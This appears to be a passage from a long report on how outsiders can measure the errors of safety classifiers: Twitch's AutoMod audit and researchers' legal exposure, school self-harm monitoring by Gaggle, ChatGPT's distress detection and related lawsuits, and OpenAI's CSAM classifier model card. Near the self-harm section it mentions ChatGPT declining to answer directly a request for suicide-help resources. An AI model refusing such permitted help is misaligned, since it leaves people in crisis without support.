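As with Perspective, outsiders could see which words mattered but not why. The researchers also couldn't inspect the blocklist, which seemed to protect groups unequally. In a test with the race and religion filter switched off, the blocklist accounted for 37% of the anti-Black hate that Twitch caught, but only 6% of the anti-Jewish hate and 9% of the anti-Muslim hate. The team thought one notorious slur might explain the gap.

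The audit could not determine how often AutoMod errs in ordinary chat, because nobody outside Twitch knows how common hate is there or what it usually looks like. Live chat is full of in-jokes and half-sentences that make sense only to people following the stream. When the team mixed 100 hateful messages with 100 harmless ones, AutoMod blocked the same 35 hateful messages as before. Unrelated messages nearby therefore made no difference, but this is weak evidence of how AutoMod would treat a real conversation. The tests covered only English text, and the researchers did not try Smart Detection, an optional feature that learns from a channel's own moderators.

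Twitch repeatedly banned the bots, even though they stayed within its limit on how fast an account may post. The researchers suspected that its anti-fraud systems were responsible but never learned the reason. To continue testing, they registered about 30 accounts, using personal and disposable phone numbers and alias e-mail addresses. They sent Twitch their findings before publication, but their paper mentions no reply.

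### When breaking the rules becomes a legal risk

Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that their posts broke Twitch's terms of service. They say that *Sandvig v. Barr*, a 2020 US court ruling, protects research of this kind, but it protects less than they suggest. The researchers in that case wanted to create fake profiles on job sites to test for discrimination, and sued the government because they feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking. A federal judge in Washington decided that breaking a website's terms is not in itself a crime under the act, then dismissed the case because the researchers no longer had reason to fear prosecution. He did not decide whether they had a constitutional right to run the test, and websites could still close their accounts or sue them for breach of contract.

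Other courts have since narrowed the hacking law further. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't break it merely by misusing access they already have. The justices left open whether written terms, as opposed to technical barriers, can put part of a computer off limits. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, lifted an order that had kept Perplexity's AI shopping tool off Amazon. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of hacking laws. The court left that ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

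However, that tool was acting for Amazon's own customers, and a tester who has been told to leave is in a weaker position. In 2016 the same court found that Power Ventures had broken the hacking law by continuing to use Facebook after Facebook formally demanded that it stop and tried to block it. It is less clear whether an automatic ban with no explanation counts as a similar warning, and this matters to a team that is using its thirtieth account.

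Contract claims are harder to defeat than hacking claims. In 2022, the data company hiQ Labs persuaded the Ninth Circuit that collecting public LinkedIn profiles was probably not hacking. Later that year, a lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping (automated copying of web pages) and using fake accounts. hiQ was a business, but the terms made no exception for academics.

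The most important test of such claims against researchers is X's suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit. In 2023, when X was still called Twitter, the group reported 100 hateful posts by paying subscribers and found 99 still up four days later. According to MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*, X sued, alleging that the group had broken X's terms by scraping posts and that its reports had scared away advertisers. X also brought a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

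Judge Breyer dismissed *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al* (Breyer, 2024), concluding that X wanted to punish the center for what it had said. X hoped to recover advertising money it had lost because of the center's published reports, not because scraping had damaged its computers. Breyer also struck X's state-law claims under California's anti-SLAPP statute, which lets a court throw out a suit early if it targets speech on a public issue and the plaintiff is unlikely to win.

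X appealed. According to MediaPost, it describes the dispute as a "garden-variety contract- and tort-law case" that the judge wrongly turned into one about free speech. This argument has some merit, since breaking a promise not to scrape is normally still a breach even if the person goes on to publish something. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers* sets out the opposing view, that companies should not be able to use contract claims to recover for reputational damage. Otherwise a platform could demand millions over an accurate report without having to show that anything in it was false, as it would in a libel case. At a hearing in 2026, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*, one judge questioned X's claim for contract damages and another doubted that the defendants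 could be liable for publishing true information. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

Even if X loses, platforms have other options. Since November 2024, X's terms have set a price of $15,000 for every million posts that someone views or collects in a day without permission. The fixed sum could spare X from proving what the scraping cost it, though a court might rule it a penalty and refuse to enforce it. A company can also sue abroad, where California's statute doesn't apply. *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules* (Varona, 2025) reports that the Ninth Circuit lifted an order blocking X's Irish defamation suit against Media Matters, another watchdog, because the group had waited too long to try to move the dispute to California.

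Defending such a case has become riskier in California too. In October 2025, the Ninth Circuit decided that defendants who lose an anti-SLAPP motion in federal court can't appeal immediately (Haynes Boone, *Ninth Circuit Eliminates Right of Immediate Appeal from Denials of California Anti-SLAPP*, 2025). A small research group might have to pay for years of litigation before a higher court considered its free-speech defence.

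A platform can also stop research without going to court. New York University's Ad Observatory asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them. In October 2020 Facebook demanded that the project shut the extension down, and in August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts. The researchers also lost access to Facebook's ad archive, which they had been using for other work. Facebook said it was protecting privacy in line with its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. No court examined that explanation, because Facebook never sued, but the agency replied publicly that the settlement did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research.

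### Why companies forbid it, and what a safe harbour would change

Companies have good reasons for banning bots and fake accounts. In 2021 attackers used waves of automated accounts to flood Twitch streamers with abuse, often choosing targets by race or sexuality. A bot that posts slurs for a study looks much the same as one that posts them to hurt somebody, and a rule against both is easy to enforce. Privacy is also a serious concern. Cambridge Analytica got the data it used for political campaigns from an academic's Facebook app, which had collected information about tens of millions of people, most of whom had never installed it.

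In *Statement of Daphne Keller*, her testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Keller (2022) argues for more access but takes these objections seriously. She says that scraping has produced some of the most important research on platforms. However, a scraper might also discover that a public figure uses a pseudonym in an infertility support group, and she doubts that there is an easy rule for what researchers may then publish. She ranks the risk that disclosures will help bad actors game the system among the most important concerns. But she also warns that if only platforms can see what they remove, they will keep checking "their own homework".

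These objections apply more to some projects than to others. The AutoMod team collected no personal data from Twitch users and showed its messages to nobody outside the team, so the only remaining concerns were the evasion risk and some extra traffic. A ban on all automation treats this project the same as the Ad Observatory and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which raised greater privacy concerns because they handled real people's material.

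A safe harbour would separate them by promising researchers protection if they follow certain rules. In 2018 the Knight First Amendment Institute asked Facebook to allow journalists and researchers to scrape public data and run temporary test accounts, provided that they worked in the public interest and protected users' privacy. Facebook did not adopt the proposal. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, made a similar proposal for companies that run generative AI systems. It has two parts:

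- A legal safe harbour, in which the company promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows agreed rules for avoiding harm and reporting problems.
- A technical safe harbour, in which the company also promises not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work. An independent body such as a university could vet the researchers, or someone independent could review suspensions.

The second promise would have mattered more to the AutoMod team, who lost accounts but faced no lawsuit. But a company that knows which accounts belong to testers can treat them differently. An outside body could reduce this risk by keeping a list of testers' accounts and identifying an account only after the company had banned it. In a 2025 follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and another group of colleagues also proposed standard forms for reporting flaws and a central body to pass reports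 on to every affected company.

So far, protection for researchers mostly covers computer security. Several AI companies promise not to sue people who find security holes and report them through the proper channel. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. Someone who shows that a filter blocks harmless messages about gay people has found a fault, but it isn't obviously a security flaw. The department's policy also doesn't stop a company from suing.

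The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, one of the bills Keller discussed, would go further by protecting researchers and journalists who scrape platforms or run research accounts, subject to privacy rules. It does not appear to have passed. Keller also wanted Congress to shield platforms from lawsuits over data they were forced to disclose, which would remove one of their reasons for refusing. The EU has concentrated on giving researchers a right to platform data, which does not by itself allow them to open thirty accounts and post test messages.

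## Self-harm detection in schools and in ChatGPT

The researchers who tested AutoMod knew which of their messages were hateful because people had already labelled them. Nobody has comparable labels for self-harm. Many American schools run software that scans what students write for signs that they may hurt themselves, and OpenAI runs classifiers over ChatGPT conversations for the same purpose. The companies publish very little about how often either system is wrong. Most of what the public knows about the school software comes from records requests. For ChatGPT, it comes from OpenAI's figures, lawsuits and tests of what the chatbot shows its users.

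### What would count as a correct alert

If the software flags a student's diary entry, the alert could be correct in three senses. The first is that the entry expresses suicidal thoughts, which a careful reader can judge from the text. The second is that the student is in serious distress, which somebody has to find out by talking to them. The third is that the student would have attempted suicide if nobody had stepped in. Vendors who say their software saves lives are claiming that a student would otherwise have died, which nobody can observe.

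Clinicians cannot predict suicide well either. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, quotes Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. If only deaths counted as correct predictions, a system that flagged exactly those hundred people would have a precision of 3% or 4%, although most of the survivors may well have needed help. The best predictors are earlier suicide attempts and self-harm, and a program that reads someone's messages usually has no information about either.

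A school also can't tell from its records whether an alert prevented a suicide attempt. If a counsellor talks to a flagged student and nothing happens afterwards, the counsellor may have prevented an attempt, or the student may never have been in danger. Missed cases are hard to count too, since a school will usually hear about a death but may never hear about an attempt that a student kept secret.

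Researchers could get around this by comparing suicide rates in schools with and without the software. However, if 5 in 100,000 students died by suicide each year, the study would need about 7 million student-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall in deaths. Gaggle, one of the best-known vendors, monitors about 6 million students. Attempts are more common than deaths, so a study of attempts could be smaller. But the software may reveal attempts that a school would otherwise have missed, which could make schools that use it appear to have more attempts.

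The simplest check is whether the flagged text expresses suicidal thoughts. Even that requires someone to read private writing by people in distress, many of them children.

### From a school laptop to a counsellor

About 1,500 school districts use Gaggle, according to *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press. A machine-learning model scans what students write or search for on school devices at any hour, and on their own devices when they log into a school account. When it detects a possible sign of self-harm, bullying or violence, it sends a screenshot to Gaggle's human reviewers. If they think the problem may be serious, they alert the school, by phone if the danger seems imminent. In rare cases where nobody answers, they may ask the police to check on the student.

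An alert that reaches a school has therefore passed both the model and a reviewer. A district's records can show how well the two perform together, but not how much the model flags or the reviewers discard.

Other vendors include GoGuardian, Securly and Lightspeed. A US Senate investigation found that more than 7,000 schools or districts used GoGuardian's monitoring products in 2021. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *School surveillance systems threaten student privacy, new Knight Institute lawsuit alleges* explains that districts can change the vendors' standard lists of keywords and blocked websites. Two schools with the same product may therefore run quite different filters, and testing one would reveal little about the other.

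### What reporters found in district records

The table shows what reporters learned about Gaggle in four districts, from records requests and public school-board meetings.

| District | Period | Alerts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | 10 months | More than 1,200 | Officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues |
| Vancouver, Washington | October 2023 to October 2024 | Nearly 2,200 students flagged, about 10% of enrolment | Many were serious and many were false alarms |
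| Owasso, Oklahoma | 2023–24 school year | Close to 1,000, of which 281 concerned suicide | The district published no breakdown of outcomes |
| Polk County, Florida | Four years | Nearly 500 | 72 led to involuntary hospitalisation |

Lawrence is the only district with a reported share of false alarms. Lurye (2025) reports in *Schools are using AI to spy on students* that the AP calculated this share from records it requested from the district. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. In one case, the principal's office summoned students from a photography class because Gaggle had wrongly flagged their photos for nudity. The software had already deleted the photos from their school accounts, and students cleared themselves by showing copies they had kept elsewhere. Another student said Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental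 health".

If almost two-thirds of the alerts were non-issues, Gaggle's precision in Lawrence was a little over one-third. This is not obviously a bad result for a system that looks for something rare. But the figure covers every kind of alert, including nudity and violence, so the precision for self-harm alone could be higher or lower. School officials decided what counted as a non-issue, and an official can dismiss an alert about a student who really is struggling. The district later adjusted the software's settings to reduce false alarms. Nobody searched the unflagged writing for students whom Gaggle had missed, so the records can't be used to calculate recall.

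The Polk County figures are even harder to interpret. About one alert in seven led to a hospitalisation under the Baker Act, a Florida law that lets the authorities have people examined against their will if they may be a danger to themselves or others. This shows that officials took the alerts seriously, but not how many of the 72 hospitalised students would have hurt themselves or how many were worse off for being taken to hospital. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told the AP that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging.

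The harm from a false alarm depends on how the school responds. One Vancouver student had to visit the principal's office over a short story with a mildly violent scene, and thought this "a bit much". In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans in a chat that Gaggle was monitoring. Police arrested her the same morning, and according to her mother she was strip-searched and spent the night in a cell. State law required schools to report any threat of mass violence immediately. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished it had treated the joke as "a teachable moment". The same alert could have led to only a conversation, so parents can learn little from a false-alarm rate unless they also know the school's policy.

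An alert can do harm even when it is correct. In the Vancouver records, the software had potentially outed at least six students to school staff after they wrote about being gay or transgender or struggling with their gender. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. The board stopped using Gaggle in 2023.

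### The case that alerts save lives

Gaggle has told school districts that it saved 5,790 students' lives between 2018 and 2023. The digital-rights group EFF objects that Gaggle designed the measure itself and keeps its model secret. The objection is fair because the figure depends on what Gaggle assumes would have happened to those students without an alert.

School officials have better evidence, though it consists of individual cases. Staff could see that the students needed help without having to prove that they would otherwise have died. Officials in Lawrence said the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. A Vancouver counsellor interviewed by Bryan and Lurye reported receiving three or four alerts a month and said the district contacted parents immediately in about half of these cases. Often the family had not known anything was wrong. In the Highline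 district near Seattle, a middle-school student who may have been trafficked deliberately wrote messages that Gaggle would pick up, to ask staff for help.

These cases do not show whether the software reduces suicide overall, or whether the money would do more good elsewhere. Vancouver's latest three-year contract cost $328,036, about the cost of employing one extra counsellor. A 2023 study by the research organisation RAND found "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks and reported that nobody had comprehensively examined how such programs affect suicide prevention. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote it, said that more alerts will not help a school with too few counsellors to respond to them. School officials told the reporters that they believed the software had saved lives but that they did not track how well it worked.

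Nobody has shown an effect on deaths, which is unsurprising given the size of study required. A district could more easily record what a counsellor found after each alert, whether the student was already receiving help and whether the family knew. This would at least show how often a school learns something new from the software.

### Student privacy and other reasons for refusal

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), the main federal law on student records, generally bars schools that receive federal money from releasing information that identifies a student unless a parent consents, or the student does if 18 or older. Schools may share records without consent in a health or safety emergency, and with organisations that carry out certain studies for schools. They may also release records after removing whatever would let someone in the school community identify the student.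 Deleting a name is often not enough, because classmates may recognise the author of an essay about a parent's illness or a break-up.

A district can publish the number of alerts, their categories and what officials concluded about each, but it can seldom publish the writing that triggered them. The AP could therefore count the alerts Lawrence officials had dismissed, but outside experts could not easily check whether those decisions were right.

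Reporters saw the writing itself in Vancouver, but only by accident. The district answered their request with links to almost 3,500 unredacted documents, without realising that anyone with a link could open them. The documents included poems, essays and role-play with chatbots, as well as writing about suicide, addiction and eating disorders. Gaggle said the links had to work without a login so that staff could respond quickly to alerts on their phones at night. It has since limited access without a login to the first 72 hours. The leak gave outsiders their most detailed view of what triggers the software, but it also gave districts good reason to be more careful with future requests.

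Not every refusal rests on FERPA. The Knight First Amendment Institute asked the Grapevine-Colleyville district in Texas which keywords and websites it monitored or blocked, a list that would identify no student. The district cited a computer security exemption in the state's records law, and the institute sued. Jennifer Jones, a lawyer at the institute, says the district never explained how releasing the list would endanger its network.

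A more plausible reason for secrecy is that students who knew the list could avoid the words on it. Some already evade the software without the list; the Vancouver counsellor said that students find a workaround once they know it is flagging them. Publishing the list would make this easier, and schools would particularly want to notice a student who is determined to hide suicidal thoughts. But parents cannot object to a district monitoring discussion of sexual orientation, for example, if they do not know about it. A district could disclose the categories it monitors and who chose them while withholding the exact phrases.

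Even requesters with a strong legal claim may wait a long time. Nine current and former students sued the Lawrence district in August 2025, arguing that Gaggle's monitoring violated their privacy and press freedom. During the case, the district quietly replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods. *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) reports that student journalists requested the contracts and internal messages about the change and waited months for meaningful answers. A federal judge, Kathryn Vratil, found that the district had not acted in good faith. The court ordered it to hand over the documents and, in summer 2026, to pay more than $113,000 in legal fees under the Kansas Open Records Act. A jury trial on the monitoring itself is due in January 2027. An entry in the AI Incident Database's *Lawrence Public Schools (USD 497)* also mentions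 a report that Gaggle had blocked an e-mail containing a records request.

Public records laws apply to public bodies, so they cover a private vendor's information only if the vendor has given it to public customers such as school districts. The AP found that vendors closely guard their false-alarm rates, and that the public cannot learn them unless schools keep their own count. OpenAI's customers are mostly individuals rather than school districts, so there are even fewer records to request.

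### How ChatGPT responds to signs of distress

OpenAI uses detection in several ways, some of which users cannot see. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes classifiers that block replies that go against the model's safety training, with stronger protection for minors. The company has also trained ChatGPT to refer people to a crisis line if they express suicidal intent. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI then began to route some conversations with signs of acute distress to a "reasoning" model, which the company says applies its safety rules more consistently.

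Parents who use ChatGPT's parental controls, introduced in September 2025, also get safety notifications about their teenagers. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact, whom the company would notify when the user might need support. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private.

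The feature involves more consent than Gaggle's alerts because an adult has to choose a trusted contact in advance. But a false alarm could reveal something to a friend that the user had not meant to share, and a contact who gets no alert may wrongly conclude that the user is fine. To judge these risks, users would need to know how often the alerts are wrong and how many crises they miss. OpenAI does not appear to have published precision, recall or a false-positive rate for these notifications or for the detection behind them.

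In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content that it should have blocked, usually because the classifier "underestimates the severity" of the content. OpenAI said it was adjusting the thresholds but gave no figures for how this would change the number of misses or false alarms. It also acknowledged that the chatbot's own safety training can weaken over a long exchange. ChatGPT may suggest a crisis line at first but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules.

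### Estimating how many users are in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* gave the first detailed figures. The company estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculated that this was 1.2 million people, since more than 800 million used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, but this figure includes implicit indicators as well as explicit ones, so the two estimates do not measure quite the same thing.

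To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, reviewed its definitions with outside mental-health experts and analysed ChatGPT's live traffic. It called the results an initial analysis and warned that they might "change materially" as its methods improved. It did not publish how many conversations it examined, a margin of error or the error rates of whatever system it used to find them.

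With an event this rare, those error rates matter a great deal. If OpenAI simply counted the users its system flagged, the true share would be

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

If the system flags 0.15% of users, catches 90% of those who really show signs of suicidal intent and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest, the true share would be about 0.06%, or some 450,000 people a week. If it instead made no false alarms but caught only half the real cases, the true share would be 0.3%, or 2.4 million people. OpenAI may have corrected for such errors, for example by having people check a sample, but it does not say so. In a footnote, it explains that it has to accept some false positives to get useful recall, and compares the problem to screening for a rare disease.

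In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that its new model's replies met the company's standards 91% of the time in more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77% for the previous version, as judged by an automated grader. These scores do not measure how often the company detects a person at risk, though readers could easily mistake them for the classifier's accuracy. Clinicians who rated replies to conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

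### What the Raine family alleges

Adam Raine, a teenager from Orange County, California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint alleges that the company's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with a confidence above 50% and 23 above 90%, yet nobody stepped in and the conversations continued. According to Platformer, an amended complaint that October also alleged that OpenAI had cut short its safety testing and that its instructions to the model were to keep talking, without switching to another subject, if a user brought up self-harm.

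OpenAI denies responsibility for his death and has said that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. In its February 2026 update, it asked people to reserve judgment, saying that initial filings often leave out relevant facts.

OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its classifier could underestimate severity and so fail to raise a flag. The family alleges a different problem, that the flags existed and the company had no adequate response to them. If the family's figures are right, retraining the classifier would not have fixed that. However, the family sued before OpenAI had to produce its internal records, and the complaint cites the company's moderation API, which outsiders can query. Some of the scores may therefore come from running his messages through that API afterwards, and may not match what OpenAI's systems recorded at the time.

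Litigation can settle such questions because a court can order a company to hand over logs, thresholds and test results. Families often already have the conversations. Charbel Habib, a Lebanese father who is suing OpenAI over the death of his 15-year-old son, told KQED how many times particular words appeared in three of his son's sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). But a transcript does not contain the scores OpenAI's classifiers gave each message or the rules for acting on those scores.

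The litigation is slow, and no court appears to have decided yet whether the Raines' allegations are true. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge ordered 13 cases, including the Raines', to be coordinated at the end of January 2026. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the proceeding had grown to 33 cases by 1 December.

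Other cases could also produce evidence. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly alleging that it made unfounded claims that its products were safe, and Florida had brought a similar suit in June. Nine state courts may now consider many of the same claims in parallel (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Any of them could order OpenAI to disclose how its detection performed. But courts often let companies keep such documents confidential, and a settlement could end a case before the public sees them.

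Families who use this route to see OpenAI's records give up some of their own privacy, because they must expect requests for information in return. According to a document seen by the Financial Times, OpenAI asked the Raines for a list of everyone who had attended their son's memorial, along with photographs, videos and eulogies. The family's lawyers called this "intentional harassment". OpenAI has said that it seeks only information relevant to the case.

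### Testing the alerts from outside

Researchers can test what ChatGPT shows its users without a lawsuit. In February 2026, a team led by the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published a test of ChatGPT Health, a version for medical questions that OpenAI had launched the month before. *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) calls the test the first independent safety review of the tool.

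The team wrote cases from 21 medical specialties, ranging from minor complaints to emergencies, and used guidelines from 56 medical societies to decide how urgently each patient needed care. They gave the chatbot 16 versions of each case, varying details such as the patient's race and gender, whether the patient had insurance, and whether someone played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than needed in more than half of the cases that doctors considered emergencies.

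The cases involving suicide tested whether the tool would show an alert directing the user to the 988 crisis line. The alert sometimes appeared in lower-risk cases but did not appear in some higher-risk ones, including some in which the user described a specific plan for self-harm. If the alert appears whenever a risk score passes a fixed threshold, the tool must have scored some lower-risk cases above some higher-risk ones, and changing the threshold would not correct that.

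But the alert may depend on more than a score. As with Bluesky's missing labels, a tester cannot tell from the end result which step failed. If no alert appears, the classifier may have missed the danger, or it may have detected it and routed the conversation to another model, as OpenAI says it sometimes does. A reply that recommends a crisis line does not prove that a classifier flagged anything, because OpenAI has trained the chatbot to recommend one by itself. Someone testing with a single account would also not see notifications to parents and trusted contacts, which go to those people's accounts.

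The Mount Sinai test directly measured the visible response, which is what matters to a person in danger. But it cannot show how often the hidden classifier errs in real conversations, because the researchers chose the cases and the results describe a single point in time.

A system can also fail by being too cautious. Saltz and Leibowicz summarise a RAND comparison of three chatbots in which ChatGPT declined to answer directly when researchers asked for the best online resources for someone having suicidal thoughts. A test that counted only missed crises would have scored this refusal as a success.

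### Evidence without other people's conversations

The strongest reason not to share conversations about suicide is that it could discourage people from talking at all. Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people avoid crisis lines because they fear the police will come or a hospital will hold them against their will. Someone who turns to a chatbot for this reason may stop if researchers can read what they write. Monitoring has already had this effect on some students. A girl in Owasso told reporters that once she learned about Gaggle, she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period.

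Removing names offers limited protection, since a long conversation about someone's family, job and illness can still identify them. Chatbot conversations also lack the protection that American law gives to medical records. The Vancouver leak happened even though nobody involved meant to publish anything.

These reasons justify withholding the conversations, but not the error rates. Without releasing any messages, OpenAI could have clinicians review a sample of flagged and unflagged conversations, then publish the precision, estimated recall and sample size, with separate figures for teenagers and for different languages. By October 2025, more than 170 clinicians had already helped it improve and judge the chatbot's replies. Outsiders would still have to trust the company's sampling and its definition of a crisis. At the Partnership on AI's workshop in March 2026, which OpenAI hosted, participants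 broadly agreed that it is not enough for AI companies to measure their own systems against their own standards.

Researchers could also ask users to donate their chat histories and explain what was happening in their lives at the time, which would help with the problem of unknown outcomes. If OpenAI attached its internal flags, researchers could also see which crises it had detected. In the EU, a flagged person may already have a legal right to an explanation. But donors would not be typical users. People who died cannot take part, and those who are still in crisis or deeply ashamed may not want to. Donated conversations may also contain secrets about relatives and friends who never agreed to share them.

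Simulated conversations avoid these privacy problems. Bentley, Belli and colleagues tested how well they work in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. The team, most of whom work for the mental-health company Spring Health, wrote ten profiles of imaginary users with different levels of suicide risk and of openness about it. Language models played these users in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Three clinicians rated each conversation for whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it, guided the user towards human help, responded supportively and stayed within the limits of what an AI should do.

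The clinicians agreed well with one another, scoring 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model that applied the same rules scored 0.81 against their consensus, so others could repeat the test cheaply whenever a chatbot changes. The imaginary users were the weak point, because the clinicians gave mixed ratings for how realistic they were and how well the conversations conveyed the intended level of risk. The team limited each conversation to 20 turns or 4,000 words to keep the clinicians' work manageable, so the test will probably miss some of the failures that OpenAI says occur late in long exchanges.

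Like the Mount Sinai test, this one judged only the chatbot's visible replies. But OpenAI could run the same simulated conversations through its hidden classifier and give the scores to outside testers. They could then measure the classifier's recall and false-positive rate on those conversations without reading anything a real person had written. Testers would still need real conversations to find out whether the results hold for actual users. Participants at the March workshop suggested that a trusted third party, rather than any one company, could hold sensitive conversations and make them available to researchers. Such a body would need strict access rules and strong security, and users would need to know whether a court could force it to hand over their conversations.

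## OpenAI's child-abuse image classifier and its published error rates

Outsiders have had no lawful way to measure the errors of software that detects child abuse images, and the companies that sell it have published little about them. Possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime in most countries, and OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) explains that US law forbids testing an AI model with this material even if it is simulated. Researchers therefore can't substitute invented examples, as they can when they write imaginary conversations to test how a chatbot responds to suicidal users.

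OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced the company's own detection tool on 16 November 2026. The model card that OpenAI (2026) published the same day gives error rates, some of them unflattering. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls it the first model card for any CSAM classifier. ROOST, which makes free safety software, is OpenAI's launch partner and has an interest in the tool's success.

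### Finding images that nobody has identified before

Hash matching, the established detection method, finds copies of images that experts have confirmed as abuse. Software computes a digital fingerprint of each upload and compares it with a list of fingerprints of known material. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends a perceptual hash, a kind of fingerprint that still matches after somebody resizes or compresses the picture. The lists come from organizations such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American non-profit to which companies report abuse material, and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF).

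Hash matching can't find new photographs or newly generated AI images. New photographs are especially urgent because the abuse may still be going on. *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to find new images. A developer can train a classifier on confirmed abuse images, or combine a model that detects nudity with one that estimates age, and flag any image that seems to show a naked child.

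Combining the two models avoids the need to train on illegal images, but it misses abuse in which the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit. It may also flag a photo of a baby in the bath, because the child is naked. A classifier trained on real cases is more likely to learn the difference between such photos and abuse, but it will probably be weaker on kinds of abuse and groups of children that were rare in those cases.

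A missed image may leave a child with an abuser, and a wrong flag can lead to a police investigation. In 2021, Google's system flagged medical photographs that a father in San Francisco had taken of his toddler for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore his account. OpenAI said in 2025 that its child-safety team reported every instance of CSAM to NCMEC and immediately banned the account, so a reviewer who wrongly confirms a flag can seriously harm a user.

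### Why customers could not compare products

François and colleagues count fewer than five commercial classifiers for new abuse images. Safer, from the non-profit Thorn, and Google's Content Safety API account for the overwhelming majority of the outside tools that platforms have disclosed using. Customers typically can't find out which detection method a product uses, let alone how often it misses AI-generated images. François and colleagues say, from their own experience rather than a survey, that organisations routinely give up on these tools because they can't evaluate them or work out how to integrate them. They also say that a lack of evidence about how the tools work has halted some child-safety programmes in the EU.

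A platform that buys a classifier can check its precision on the images it flags. To measure recall, the platform would need a collection of confirmed abuse images, which it has no clear legal right to build. Vendors also avoid keeping the images. Hive's *CSAM Detection*, the documentation for a classifier it offers with Thorn, explains that the system turns each picture into a list of numbers, deletes the picture and classifies the numbers. Hive therefore avoids storing CSAM, but it has no picture to re-examine if a score looks wrong.

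Text classifiers are easier to test because written prompts contain no abuse images. Anyone can download urtho's *Qwen3-CSAM-Guard-0.6b-v1*, a small multilingual model that flags requests to generate CSAM, and try it on their own prompts. The model could help an image generator refuse such requests, but it can't classify photographs.

Vendors had little commercial reason to solve the problem. In most of AI, developers choose among many similar models, so a company can win customers by documenting how well its model works. François and colleagues argue that child-safety vendors never faced this pressure, because their market has few buyers and sellers and changing supplier is expensive.

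### Training and testing on NCMEC's cases

OpenAI had been one of these customers. In September 2025, it was using Thorn's classifier to look for new abuse images among uploads to its products. To build its own classifier, OpenAI needed data it could not lawfully collect itself. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that a partnership with NCMEC allowed OpenAI to train and evaluate the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases.

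The model card describes an offline and an online evaluation. In an offline evaluation, the developer runs the classifier on labelled images held back from training, so it can count the misses and calculate recall. An online evaluation uses real uploads, which gives a realistic measure of precision. According to ROOST, the card explains why precision can differ so much between the two evaluations.

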